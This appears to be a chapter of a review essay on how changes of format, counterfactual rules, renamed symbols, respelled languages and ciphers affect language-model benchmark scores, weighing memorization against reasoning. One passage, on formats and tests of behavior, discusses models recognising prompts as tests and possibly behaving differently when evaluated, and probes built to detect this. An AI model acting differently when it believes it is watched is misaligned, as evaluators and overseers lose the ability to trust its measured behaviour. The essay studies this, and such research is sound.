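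These are worst cases, so a typical change would lower scores less. Typos and missing words also damage the text, which a change of format does not. Padding is closer to a pure change of format, and it lowered the two commercial models' scores by less than two points.

Romanou and colleagues also split the variation in each model's results into two parts. Let *Y* be 1 when the model answers correctly and 0 when it doesn't, across all questions and all versions of them. Then

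Var(*Y*) = variance between questions + average variance within a question.

A model's results vary partly because some questions are consistently easier for it than others, and partly because it can get the same question right in one version and wrong in another. Romanou and colleagues call the second source's share of the total variation "brittleness". It was roughly half for most of the open models they tested and over a quarter for the commercial ones.

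A large share doesn't necessarily mean a large effect. Here are two made-up models, each tested on 100 questions.

| | Always right | Always wrong | Right in half the versions | Average score | Variance within questions | Total variance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 20 | 20 | 70% | 0.05 | 0.21 | 24% |
| Model B | 96 | 0 | 4 | 98% | 0.01 | 0.0196 | 51% |

A change of format could move Model A's score by 20 points but Model B's by no more than 4, even though Model B looks twice as sensitive to format. Format accounts for a high share of Model B's variation because the model gets almost everything right, which leaves little variation of any kind. Similarly, the researchers say that once models have mastered a benchmark's content, much of the remaining variation comes from the prompt. They also ran each version only once, so any randomness in a model's answers counts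 as sensitivity to the prompt.

Written step-by-step reasoning helped Claude Opus 4.5 only a little on questions with typos, missing words or extra spaces, reducing its average loss from 2.8 to 2.4 points. Romanou and colleagues limited GPT-5 to minimal reasoning and acknowledge that it might do better with more.

For leading models from 2025, harmless changes to an otherwise clean prompt lowered scores by between zero and about six points, and often by less than two. Later models may well lose less, but comparable tests of them are hard to find. A 12-point drop, as in the earlier example, would be surprisingly large for a change of layout alone.

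An unusual notation could still lower scores much more. The prompts in these studies were in ordinary English or common formats such as JSON, so the results are only weak evidence of how well a model would read a notation it has rarely seen. Qwen3-32B's success rate of about 88% at turning Lisp expressions into infix is more relevant, and it isn't far above the *d* of 5/6 in the example.

### When the format is part of the job

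Sometimes an evaluator wants to know about failures caused by the format. A programmer who sends GPT-4 a request in JSON and gets back a page of reasoning has no working code, even if the model could have written it in reply to plain text. Someone who works in Lisp needs a model that can read Lisp. For these users, the right score is the one measured in the format they use, with no adjustment for the format's difficulty. The evaluator only has to describe the result as the ability to solve certain problems in that format.

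This defense doesn't apply to × + 3 4 − 10 2, since hardly anyone sends a model arithmetic in bracketless prefix notation. A model that can't learn this notation from a short explanation may still understand arithmetic well, because learning a notation is a separate skill, and a person can be good at one and bad at the other. An evaluator could object that anyone who really understands arithmetic can pick up the notation, and the objection has some force, because an ability that works in only one notation is less useful. An evaluator who wants to measure how well a model learns a notation should choose sums the model can certainly do, so that only the notation is in question.

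If a little practice with a format raises a model's score to its usual level, the earlier low score mostly reflected unfamiliarity. *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026) compares multiple-choice, true-or-false, fill-in-the-blank and open-ended versions of the same questions, and examines whether training on several of these formats makes a model more consistent.

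### Formats and tests of behavior

Format can also affect tests of how a model behaves, such as whether it is honest, because a model may act differently if it treats a prompt as a test. A common way to measure whether models can tell tests from ordinary use is to train a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained one on Llama 3.1 8B to distinguish benchmark questions from ordinary user prompts. It labeled 94.5% of user prompts as tests when they were put into a benchmark layout, but almost none when they were only given a formal, academic tone. The error rate fell to 7.2% with a second probe, trained on both kinds of prompt in both layouts. This probe may still have relied on something other than the purpose of the prompt, since all the conversational "tests" came from a single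 collection of dialogues. In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, Singh and Chaudhary (2026) asked small models to say whether a prompt was a test and explain why. Models with under 5 billion parameters gave the layout or artificial-looking details as the reason over 90% of the time. At around 12 billion parameters, this fell to about 60%, and the models more often recognized a benchmark or reasoned about the purpose of the prompt. An odd notation might therefore make a prompt look less like a standard benchmark to a small model, while a larger model might treat it as something only a tester would write. If a model behaves differently in the new format, the evaluator can't assume that the notation itself is the reason.

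## Tasks with changed rules, and checks that the model understood them

Counterfactual tasks change a rule instead of the notation, so a remembered answer is usually no longer correct.

*Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) gives the example of 27 + 62, which is 89 in base 10. In base 9, a column carries when it reaches nine. The right-hand column is 7 + 2 = 9, so we write 0 and carry 1. The left-hand column is 2 + 6 + 1 = 9, so we again write 0 and carry 1, and the answer is 100. Converting to base 10 confirms this, since 27 is 2 × 9 + 7 = 25, 62 is 6 × 9 + 2 = 56, and 25 + 56 is 81, or 9 × 9. A model that recalls 89 is wrong, and 89 isn't a possible answer because base 9 has no digit 9.

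The evaluator has to choose sums whose answers differ between the two bases. For example, 12 + 34 is 46 in both base 9 and base 10 because neither column reaches nine, so a model that ignored the new rule would still get it right.

A wrong answer may mean that the model has no general method of adding, or that it overlooked or misunderstood the instruction about base 9. Researchers therefore often add a comprehension check, an easy question that tests whether the model understood the new rule.

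### Eleven tasks under two sets of rules

The best-known study of this kind is *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023). It treats a task as a function *f* that turns an input *x* into an output under a set of conditions *w*, called a world. For addition, *x* is a pair of numerals and *w* includes the base. The default world is the one assumed in most text, such as base 10. A counterfactual world changes *w* but keeps the general procedure the same. If the two versions are equally hard, a model that has learned the general procedure should do about as well in both. A gap in performance suggests that the model relies on something that works only in the default world.

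The comprehension check uses a second, simpler function *g*, whose answers can differ between the two worlds. For number bases, Wu and colleagues asked models for the whole number that comes after a given one. In base 9, 20 comes after 18, so a model still counting in base 10 would wrongly answer 19.

(*Executable Counterfactuals* objects to the name. In the theory of causation, a counterfactual question requires working out hidden facts from what actually happened, whereas here the evaluator simply sets the base to 9. The distinction matters for testing causal reasoning but not for blocking recall.)

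Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 1.3 and the second-largest PaLM 2. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy with a prompt to think step by step, except in the program-writing task, which had no such prompt.

| Task | Changed rule | Usual rule | Changed rule | Comprehension check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base 9 | 98.2% | 38.6% | 90.0% |
| Predicting a program's output | Lists count from 1, not 0 | 73.5% | 24.8% | 90.9% |
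| Writing programs | Lists count from 1, not 0 | 82.5% | 40.5% | Same questions as above |
| Finding a sentence's subject and verb | Five other word orders | 76.0% | 66–70% | 95–100% |
| Logical deduction | Premises contradict common sense | 98.8% | 82.7% | 97.4% |
| Giving objects' coordinates | Compass turned by 180° | 98.0% | 9.0% | 100% |
| Drawing objects with code | Upside down | 86.0% | 51.0% | 99.0% |
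| Fingering guitar chords | One or two strings retuned | 42.5% | 10–26% | 100% |
| Naming a note in a melody | Other keys | 64.3% | 44.9% | 94.3% |
| Judging whether chess openings are legal | Knights and bishops swapped | 87.8% | 53.6% | 100% |
| Completing a set in the card game SET | Rule for one attribute inverted | 100% | 61.0% | 96.0% |

GPT-4 did worse under the changed rule in every task, but by very different amounts. It lost at most 10 points in the grammar task and 89 in the compass task. In chess, its score fell nearly to the 50% expected from guessing. The program-writing figures cover only the 53 problems where an ordinary Python solution would fail under the new rule.

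### What the comprehension check rules out

GPT-4's 90% on the base-9 check may overstate how often it carried correctly, because some of the check questions apparently needed no carry, and a model that ignored the base would get those right. If half the questions were like this and GPT-4 made all its mistakes on the other half, it would have carried correctly 80% of the time. At that rate per column, it would get both columns of a sum right 64% of the time, well above the 38.6% it scored. Misunderstanding the base therefore probably explains only part of the drop.

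The check gives much weaker evidence that the other models understood the changed rule. In base 9, with the step-by-step prompt, GPT-3.5 got 9.8% of sums right, Claude 0.9% and PaLM 2 0.6%, compared with 82% to 99% in base 10. Their scores on the check were 77.0%, 47.5% and 53.5%. Wu and colleagues accept that a low check score makes the results harder to interpret, but argue that drops this large still point to methods that work only in base 10. That argument is weak for Claude and PaLM 2, because a model that misunderstood the rule completely and answered every sum in base 10 would also score about zero on sums chosen to have different answers in the two bases.

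Passing the check also doesn't show that a model has had enough practice to use the rule. When Wu and colleagues put worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4's accuracy in base 9 rose to 48.1% with one example and 88.4% with sixteen. They emphasize that accuracy was still below the 99.9% in base 10 and that the gains were leveling off. But the examples closed most of the original gap, so GPT-4 could do most of these sums once it had seen enough of them worked out.

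### Common and uncommon rules

Wu and colleagues also compared several bases. Programmers often use base 16 and sometimes base 8, but hardly anyone uses base 9 or 11.

| GPT-4's accuracy | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the step-by-step prompt | 82.3% | 23.4% | 100% | 38.4% | 63.0% |
| With the step-by-step prompt | 60.2% | 38.6% | 98.2% | 56.5% | 74.0% |
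| With sixteen worked examples | 99.9% | 88.4% | 99.9% | 86.9% | 88.7% |

Without worked examples, GPT-4 did better in the two common bases than in bases 9 and 11, much as it did better on common cipher shifts. Closeness to base 10 doesn't explain this, because 9 and 11 are the closest. The number of digits to learn doesn't explain it either, because base 16 needs letters for six of its digits and should have been the hardest. Other tasks showed the same pattern. GPT-4 gave correct coordinates 71% of the time when north and south were swapped, but no more than 24% of the time under the other changes to the compass. The researchers point out that some plotting software flips the vertical axis. Among the altered guitar tunings, GPT-4 did best with drop D, which many guitarists use.

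These results could come from remembered answers or from practiced methods. Wu and colleagues suspect some memorization, because GPT-4's accuracy fell more slowly in base 10 than in other bases as the numbers got longer. On four-digit sums it was 83.4% in base 10 and 14.6% in base 9. But there are 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers, so GPT-4 can't have memorized more than a small share of the sums. Accuracy would also fall slowly with any method that makes few mistakes per column. If mistakes in each column are independent, going from two digits to four should square the accuracy. This predicts 14.9% for base 9, close to the observed 14.6%, and 96.4% for base 10. GPT-4 lost more accuracy than predicted in base 10, and far more in bases 11 and 16. It probably relied more on a practiced method that didn't carry over to base 9 than on remembered answers.

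Accuracy under the usual and changed rules tended to rise and fall together. In SET, GPT-4 scored 100% under the usual rule and 61% under the changed one when it had to find one missing card, but 24% and 6% when it had to find two. Models that were better at the usual version of a task were mostly better at the changed version too. In one exception, PaLM 2 got 84% of the ordinary compass questions right and 91% with the compass turned by 180°, while GPT-4 scored 9% on the turned version. Wu and colleagues conclude that ordinary scores are still informative and that reasoning and reciting can coexist in a model. But the correlation is only modest evidence that a model uses the same method for both versions, because a harder question will lower both scores whatever method it uses.

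### How changed rules can understate or overstate ability

Wu and colleagues give two reasons for caution about their own results. The first is that a changed task may be harder, in which case the lower score understates the model's ability. Base 11 has an extra digit symbol, and sums in base 9 have more digits on average. A musician asked for the fifth note of a tune in an unusual key may recall the note in the usual key and then transpose it, which adds a step. The researchers reply that needing this extra step may itself be a sign of dependence on the usual key.

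A changed task may also be easier than it looks, in which case the score overstates the model's ability. The model may have seen the changed condition in training, since people post rotated drawings and sums in other bases. Or it may convert the problem back into the usual form. In the logic task, Wu and colleagues replaced words to make the premises false, so a passage about dogs might become one about headphones. A model could change "headphones" back to "dogs" and then reason as usual, or even recall the answer. They tried to prevent this in the drawing task by banning functions such as "rotate", but found no good way to prevent it in the logic task.

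Reasoning models do convert problems in this way. Transcripts in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) include the base-7 sum 66 + 50. In one approach, the model converts the numbers to 48 and 35, adds them in base 10 to get 83, and converts the result back to 146. This method is valid, and the changed rule still means that remembering 66 + 50 = 116 would not help. But the model does the actual addition in base 10, where it has had plenty of practice.

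### The dispute over letter-string analogies

Wu and colleagues did not test people, so their results can't show how much harder the changed tasks are for someone who understands the rule. Researchers made that comparison during a dispute about analogies. In a letter-string analogy, the solver sees a change to one string and has to make the same change to another. If a b c d becomes a b c e, then i j k l should become i j k m, because the last letter moves one step along the alphabet. In 2023 the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 did better than 57 undergraduates on most types of these problems. They took this and other results as evidence that GPT-3 had acquired a general ability to reason by analogy.

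Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, objected that letter-string problems are available online, so GPT-3 may have learned from them. They put the alphabet in a random order beginning x y l k w b f z t n j r q a, printed it in the prompt, and lengthened the steps from one letter to two. In one problem, x y l k becomes x y l b because the last letter moves forward two places, so t n j r should become t n j a. GPT-3 scored under 10% on four of the six types of problem, while 121 students continued to do well. GPT-3 did better only on the other two types, removing a repeated letter and sorting, neither of which requires a new letter.

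Hodel and West's comprehension check was lenient. They gave GPT-3 problems using the shuffled alphabet with steps of one letter, and treated at least 30% of its original accuracy as a sign that it could process the alphabet. GPT-3 fell below that threshold on one type of problem.

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, changed the alphabet more gradually. They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters, or replaced the alphabet with a list of symbols, and tested 263 people and three GPT models. On the simplest problems, people averaged 75% over all the alphabets, compared with 49% for GPT-3, 45% for GPT-4 and 35% for GPT-3.5. People's accuracy stayed about the same across alphabets, while the models' accuracy fell, especially with symbols. The models usually passed a check that asked for the letter before or after a given one. On harder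 problems, such as longer or reversed strings, people averaged only 36%, which left much less room for a difference.

In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied to Hodel and West and to an earlier version of Lewis and Mitchell's study. They argued that a model could understand the analogy and still fail, because a shuffled alphabet requires it to work out each letter's position by counting, which language models were known to do badly. To test this, they used a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. Given that q a h v becomes q a h m, it wrote code to look up the letters' positions, though nobody had told it to use code or to look up positions. It found that the last letter's position had changed from 15 to 17, and correctly changed k w b f to k w b t.

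With code, GPT-4's accuracy was not significantly different from people's, but without code it was significantly worse. Human-level accuracy was not especially high here, though. Webb and colleagues' error counts imply that GPT-4 with code solved 40 of 60 problems with one-letter steps and 30 of 60 with two-letter steps. Of its 50 errors, 23 followed a different rule that also fitted the example. For instance, if x k l y w becomes x y l k w, the rule could be to sort the letters or to swap the second and fourth.

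Webb and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4 had already seen the problems, since Hodel and West had published them before its training data ended. GPT-4 with code did about as well on problems with a new shuffled alphabet as on the published ones. Without code, an older version of GPT-4, whose training data ended before the problems were published, did about as badly as the newer one. Contamination is therefore unlikely to explain the improvement with code.

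It's less clear that the code itself caused the improvement. Without code, GPT-4 was instructed to give only the answer, whereas with code it usually wrote out long reasoning as well, so some of the improvement may have come from the reasoning. The best evidence for the counting explanation is a set of ten problems that required extending a sequence by a step of two. GPT-4 got nine wrong after failing to use code to measure the step, and got the tenth right after using it.

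Counting letters also can't explain another of Lewis and Mitchell's results. They used a puzzle that Webb and colleagues invented for their original study, in which the solver fills in the missing entry in a grid of digits. When the gap could be anywhere instead of always in the last cell, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81% to 48%, while people's rose from 72% to 77%. GPT-4 correctly located the gap in all nine checks. The prompt again asked for only the answer, so written reasoning might have helped.

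The critics showed that these early models' skill depended heavily on a familiar alphabet or layout. They did not show that the models had no grasp of analogy, and GPT-4's success with code is good evidence that it had often found the rule. But people also had to look up letters in an alphabet they had never seen, and this hardly affected their performance.

### Whether the gap remains in reasoning models

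Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, gave five recent models 1,200 of these shuffled-alphabet problems.

| Model | Steps of one letter | Steps of two letters |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

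People averaged 51.5% with steps of two in Webb and colleagues' study. Long and colleagues didn't test the ordinary alphabet, so they can't say how much the shuffling lowered each model's score. It must have lowered GPT-5.4's score by less than 3 points, because GPT-5.4 scored above 97% on the shuffled alphabet.

The test uses a single shuffled alphabet, and Hodel and West's has been online since 2023, so developers may have trained on these problems. Testing the models on a newly shuffled alphabet would be an easy way to check. The lower scores may also partly reflect an answer key that rejects other valid answers. On problems with steps of two that required repairing a faulty sequence, Qwen3.8 scored 3% and GLM-5.3 scored 7%. GPT-4 with code had failed all 20 of its problems of this type, but in 16 of them it had followed another valid rule.

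Smaller open models still struggle with arithmetic in unfamiliar number bases. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested eight reasoning models with up to 120 billion parameters on numbers of one to ten digits, with 32 attempts at each problem. Every model solved every base-10 addition at least once, but an average of 40% of base-7 multiplications remained unsolved after 32 attempts. The change of base may not explain the whole gap, because multiplication is harder than addition in any base. The researchers also cut off answers at 10,240 tokens, which may have hurt models that converted long numbers to base 10 and back. Repeated attempts overcame some failures. The smallest model got 8% of three-digit base-7 additions right at the first attempt but solved 98% within 32.

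Some models also let familiar assumptions override a stated rule. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), the score of a 7-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning fell from 74.8% to 41.2% when the questions came with rules that contradicted the facts. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes reasoning models that turned a simple card-guessing problem into a more complicated two-card version.

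More recent results suggest that leading models can usually follow a simple new rule if the prompt states it. *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?* (2026) tested whether models would use a new meaning that the prompt gave to a word. With reasoning on, GPT-5.5 used the new meaning in over 99% of trials, and in none when the prompt told it to ignore that meaning. Qwen3-8B used it almost every time, even when told to ignore it. A comprehension check that only asked for the new meaning would have missed this difference.

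Models still have more difficulty when they must infer a rule and apply it despite extensive training to the contrary. Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, gave Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro everyday descriptions of worlds with different physics. In one, force produces speed instead of acceleration, so a cart stops the moment nobody is pushing it. The models had to work out the laws, state them precisely and make predictions, and they passed 6 of 15 trials. The grading was strict, and GPT-5.5 got the physics right in all five of its trials but failed three because its list of laws was repetitive or poorly organized. In four of its five trials, Gemini brought back the ordinary law that force produces acceleration.

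No model passed in a third world, where every measurable quantity shrinks by 1% per second. The models nearly always predicted the right direction of change, but they often got the size wrong because they reverted to the equations of real physics. Zhang didn't run the same test with real physics, so we can't tell from the pass rates how much of the difficulty came from the changed laws. The errors are more informative, because a model that merely found the task hard would have no particular reason to give the answer that is correct in our world.

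## Renamed objects, respelled languages and ciphers

An evaluator can also keep a problem's rules and replace the words or symbols that express it. The solution still has the same steps, but in many of these tests the answer looks different, so a model that recalls the original answer would also have to translate it.

Such disguises take away remembered answers, but they also remove names that give facts about the world and hints about what to do next. Losing that information can lower a model's score even on a question it has never seen. The replacements can also be hard to read. The table gives an item from each kind of test, simplified in some cases.

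| Test | Before | After | What the disguise removes | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | pick up *a*, stack *a* on *b* | attack *a*, overcome *a b* | Everyday knowledge about stacking, remembered plans | Misleading words or random strings |
| Language puzzle | *evsiz* ("homeless") | *ovsuz* ("homeless") | Knowledge of Turkish, remembered answers | Unfamiliar letter sequences |
| Predicting a program's output | `total = price + tax` | `l1l1 = l11l + ll1l` | Hints about purpose, links to remembered outputs | Names that are hard to tell apart |
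| Directions puzzle | 5 km north, 3 km east | 6 km north, 4 km east, 6 km south, 3 km east, 4 km west, 5 km north | The usual wording | Four more steps |
| Cipher with a shift of 3 | rakibo zlmqwe | udnler coptzh | Familiar words, likely text | Letter-by-letter work |
| Word-by-word code | Replace spaces with underscores | WYc VPu pGz HSs | Readable instructions | A dictionary and a much longer prompt |

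### Planning with renamed actions

In Blocksworld, a standard planning exercise, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks one block at a time. PlanBench, a set of planning tests for language models, includes a disguised version called Mystery Blocksworld. *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024) lists the replacement words: a block becomes an "object", an empty hand becomes "harmony", and a block that sits on another "craves" it. The prompt still explains when the solver may take each action and what the action does. Another version uses random strings instead of misleading words.

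Early models almost always failed on problems disguised in these ways. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that GPT-4 solved 210 of 600 ordinary Blocksworld problems in plain English, but only one in Mystery Blocksworld and none in the random version. In 2024 tests by the PlanBench researchers, a preview version of o1 solved nearly all the ordinary problems and about half of the Mystery ones.

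Blocksworld's ordinary names help even a solver that has memorized nothing, since anyone can guess that you have to pick a block up before you stack it. The word "attack" gives no such help and suggests something irrelevant, so GPT-4's results don't establish that it had memorized Blocksworld plans. Some meaningless names are also harder to work with than others. In *Large Language Models are In-Context Semantic Reasoners rather than Symbolic Reasoners* (2023), ChatGPT reasoned better about relations with labels like "r1" than about relations with labels like "ckxovsaq". Neither kind of label describes the relation, so the difference comes from the format.

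One result does look like interference from memory. In *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection*, a language model trained to write plans scored 0% on disguised Blocksworld and tended to answer with the original actions. It may have recognized the puzzle, or it may just have repeated the actions it had seen most in training.

Newer models do far better. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, generated 360 new tasks in eight domains, including Blocksworld, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and truck deliveries. The tasks were also much harder than PlanBench's, with up to 477 blocks in the Blocksworld problems instead of at most five. In the disguised version, random strings replaced every name, and a program checked every plan.

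| Model | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random strings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |

For comparison, the strongest conventional planning program solved 234 tasks, and the disguise makes no difference to a program of that kind.

The tasks were new, so no model could have memorized the plans, but a model could still have learned strategies for a familiar kind of puzzle and failed to connect them with the disguised version. Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning shows that it consistently recognized four of the eight disguised domains from their structure and never recognized the other four. If its score had depended on remembered strategies, it should have lost more tasks in the domains it didn't recognize. It lost seven in each group, going from 104 to 97 in the recognized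 domains and from 141 to 134 in the others.

The strings themselves made the tasks harder. Gemini 3.1 Pro used many more tokens on the disguised tasks and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536, so it may have failed some of them only because it ran out of tokens. The harder format and the loss of helpful names can explain the drops in this study even if no model was recalling answers.

### Respelled languages

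Linguistics Olympiads give school students phrases in an unfamiliar language, with translations, and ask them to work out the rules. A model that already knows the language can answer without working them out. To prevent this, *LingOly-TOO* (Khouja, Yang and colleagues, 2025) respells 82 puzzles from the UK competition in up to six ways each.

Shuffling the letters at random would have ruined many of the puzzles. In Turkish, for example, the suffix meaning "-less" is *-siz* after *e* or *i*, *-suz* after *o* or *u*, *-süz* after *ö* or *ü*, and *-sız* after *a* or *ı*. The pattern is much harder to find if the respelling splits up these pairs, so the researchers swapped only whole pairs. If *e* and *i* become *o* and *u*, then *evsiz* becomes *ovsuz*, and the suffix still matches the vowel before it. The researchers wrote separate rules for each puzzle and kept loanwords that would help a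 human solver get started. Two medalists from the international competition checked a sample and confirmed that the same reasoning still worked.

The best score fell from about 59% on the original puzzles to 48% on the respelled ones. Remembered answers can't fully explain the drop, because respelling also lowered scores on five puzzles from the 2025 competition that were not yet online. On these, Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 25% to 15% and GPT-4o from 16% to 9%.

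The models' knowledge of the languages explains more of the drop. Scores fell by nearly 60 points on the Japanese, Finnish and Italian puzzles. On the harder puzzles, the drop tended to be larger for languages with more speakers. Khouja and colleagues also removed the example translations, which made the puzzles impossible to solve by reasoning. GPT-4o still got 8% of the original questions right, compared with 2% of the respelled ones. For instance, it could translate "A doctor went to Wales" into Welsh without them.

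Majmudar and Filatova (2025), in *Can LLMs Solve and Generate Linguistic Olympiad Puzzles?*, reached a similar conclusion using puzzles in their original spellings. The model o1 got perfect scores on 19 puzzles, mostly in widely used languages such as Italian and Japanese, although most of those puzzles were also among the easier ones. On a puzzle in Afrihili, an invented language with few published texts, o1 scored 48%, while students averaged 89%.

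The respelled words also break into unusual tokens, which could make them harder to process. Khouja and colleagues tested this on Aya 23, a multilingual model, by making it read the foreign text one character at a time or with dashes between the letters.

| How the model received the text | Original spelling | Respelled |
|---|---|---|
| Normally | 8.7% | 5.0% |
| With dashes between letters | 5.1% | 4.5% |
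| One character at a time | 5.3% | 3.5% |

The paper argues that tokens don't explain the drop in scores, because splitting up the text didn't improve them. But splitting hurt the original spelling most, and when dashes split the text, the original and respelled versions scored almost the same. We would expect this if much of the original's advantage came from familiar tokens. The evidence is thin either way, since every score is below 9% and the split-up text also produced more unusable answers.

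The best estimate of how much an unfamiliar format itself lowers scores comes from a trial with people. Researchers randomly assigned 172 English speakers who knew no other language to an original or a respelled version of one of six easy puzzles. Participants averaged 21.7% on the original versions and 16.0% on the respelled ones. Few of them can have known Warlpiri, Kabyle or the other languages in the trial, so the 5.7-point drop has little to do with losing the use of prior knowledge. The drop is about a quarter of the original score, but it is only barely distinguishable from chance.

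The paper gives two figures for the models' average drop on the same six puzzles, 8.6 points in the main text and 12.8 in the appendix. In the main text, reasoning models lose 5.8 points, about the same as people. The difficulty of reading respelled words could explain the reasoning models' entire loss on these little-known languages if the main text is right, but it could not plausibly explain a loss of nearly 60 points on Japanese.

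### Renamed code

Good names help a programmer understand what code is for, but they don't affect what it does. In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) renamed everything in a set of programs and had models predict their output. The table shows accuracy on 96 solutions to competitive programming problems.

| Names in the program | GPT-4o | Qwen3-Coder 480B | DeepSeek V3 | Llama 4 Maverick |
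|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.9% | 99.3% | 99.3% | 80.2% |
| Numbered, such as "var1" | 75.5% | 94.5% | 98.6% | 65.3% |
| From an unrelated field, such as medicine | 72.1% | 89.7% | 98.6% | 63.9% |
| Strings that look alike | 68.7% | 88.4% | 91.8% | 56.4% |
| Misleading, such as "compute_max" for a sum | 82.3% | 93.8% | 97.2% | 75.5% |

The researchers then gave the programs new inputs that led to different outputs. With the original names, GPT-4o answered with the old output in 13 cases and Llama 4 Maverick in nine. A model working through the new input would hardly ever make that mistake, so this is good evidence of recall. With look-alike names, each model gave the old output in five cases. With misleading names, GPT-4o did so in two cases and Llama 4 Maverick in three.

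These counts support Le and colleagues' conclusion that names trigger recall of memorized outputs. But blocked recall doesn't explain most of the lost accuracy. Look-alike names lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 14 points and misleading names by less than a point, even though misleading names prevented the most recall. DeepSeek V3 never gave an old output on these programs, but look-alike names still lowered its accuracy by 7.5 points. Both people and models can easily confuse a name like "l11l" with "ll1l". Misleading names are ordinary words, which may make the variables easier to tell apart.

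Names matter more when the task is to explain what a program is for. GPT-4o recognized one program as a Minesweeper game, but after the renaming it only described, line by line, how the code updated a grid. Its score for summaries of this type of program fell from 87.3 to 58.7 out of 100. That drop doesn't suggest memorization, because the original names were part of the evidence of a program's purpose, and a human reader would also find the purpose harder to identify without them.

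### Recalled answers in reverse engineering

Reverse engineering means working out what a program does without its source code. Security contests test it with "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver must extract a secret string, the flag, from a program. People often post solutions online afterward, so the flag may already be in a model's training data.

Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Reveree*, tested nine Claude and GPT-5 models on 88 challenges from two collections, picoCTF and NYU-CTF. To check for recall, they gave the models only each challenge's description and asked for the flag. A solver can't normally deduce a flag without the program, so a correct answer almost certainly comes from memory. The models reproduced flags from picoCTF but showed very little recall of NYU-CTF.

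Benkraouda and colleagues also renamed challenges or paraphrased their descriptions, and the models could still solve most of those they had solved before. They infer that the models both analyze programs and remember answers. The paraphrasing alone is weak evidence for this, because the flag stays the same and models can often still recall it after rewording. The results on NYU-CTF are more convincing, because the models recalled little there to begin with. Even there, a model might recognize a challenge from the program rather than from its description, and a test that withholds the program would miss that.

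### Logic puzzles in roundabout wording

*Don't Judge a Book by its Cover* (Borah, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) made larger changes. Its procedure, Logifus, rewrites puzzles in forms meant to be logically equivalent, and its benchmark, LogiQAte, contains 1,108 of the rewritten puzzles. Rewriting lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 98% to 56% on formal logic, from 77% to 60% on number series and from 64% to 44% on directions. Two undergraduates scored up to 99% on both versions. The researchers conclude that models rely on surface patterns instead of understanding the question.

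Their rewrites often change more than the wording. In the directions puzzle in the first table, the walker ends up in the same place, but the solver has to add six movements instead of two. Some rewrites also change the meaning. One turns "A is the brother of B" into a statement that A is the husband of B's sister-in-law, so A could be B's brother or the husband of B's wife's sister.

The paper's example from formal logic has a similar flaw. It replaces "Humans are mammals" with a denial of the statement "If something exists that isn't an animal, then some human isn't a mammal." Denying an "if" statement means saying that its first part is true and its second part is false. The new version therefore says that all humans are mammals, but it also adds the claim that something exists that isn't an animal. This addition may rarely affect an answer, but it remained after two people had checked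 the rewritten premises for equivalence. Errors like this make it hard to know how many of the GPT-5 answers marked wrong were actually wrong.

In the number series, the disguise can make memory more useful. One version replaces each number with its MD5 hash, a 32-character string that a standard formula computes from a text. Nobody can run the formula backward, so a solver who sees the hash of 4 has to remember it, look it up, or hash small numbers until one matches. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-5 decoded the hashes correctly and found the missing number, 31, but then answered with the next number in the series. The undergraduates can't have decoded the hashes in their heads, so they presumably had a table or a computer.

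Borah and colleagues also tested for memorization directly by running a contamination detector, based on the model's confidence, on Llama 3.1 8B. On family-relationship puzzles, the detector's score rose from between 55% and 60% for the originals to as much as 82% for the disguised versions. The researchers took this as a sign that disguised questions make a model rely more on memory. But the originals came from public websites, and the researchers had only just written the disguised versions, so the higher score probably reflects something other than training, perhaps the repetitive phrasing of long chains of relatives.

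The drops are too large to dismiss, and some of the rewrites may be fair tests of careful reading. But we can't tell from the drops how much the models had memorized.

### Ciphers and slips of the pen

In Musawi and Lu's cipher tests, GPT-4o produced the correct method but still gave wrong answers. They asked it for a table of letter substitutions followed by the answer. The tables were correct at every shift, but at a shift of 6 GPT-4o got only 10% of the English texts right and none of the nonsense ones. When they asked for a Python function instead, the code always worked, but GPT-4o's own answers were often wrong.

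Musawi and Lu suggest that GPT-4o had memorized the tables and the code. Perhaps it had, but someone can understand a method and still make mistakes carrying it out. As in the addition tests, a single mistake makes the whole answer wrong.

Musawi and Lu asked DeepSeek-R1 five times to encipher "rakibo zlmqwe" with a shift of 3, which gives "udnler coptzh". Four of the answers had two neighboring letters swapped, and the fifth had one wrong letter. They counted all five as failures.

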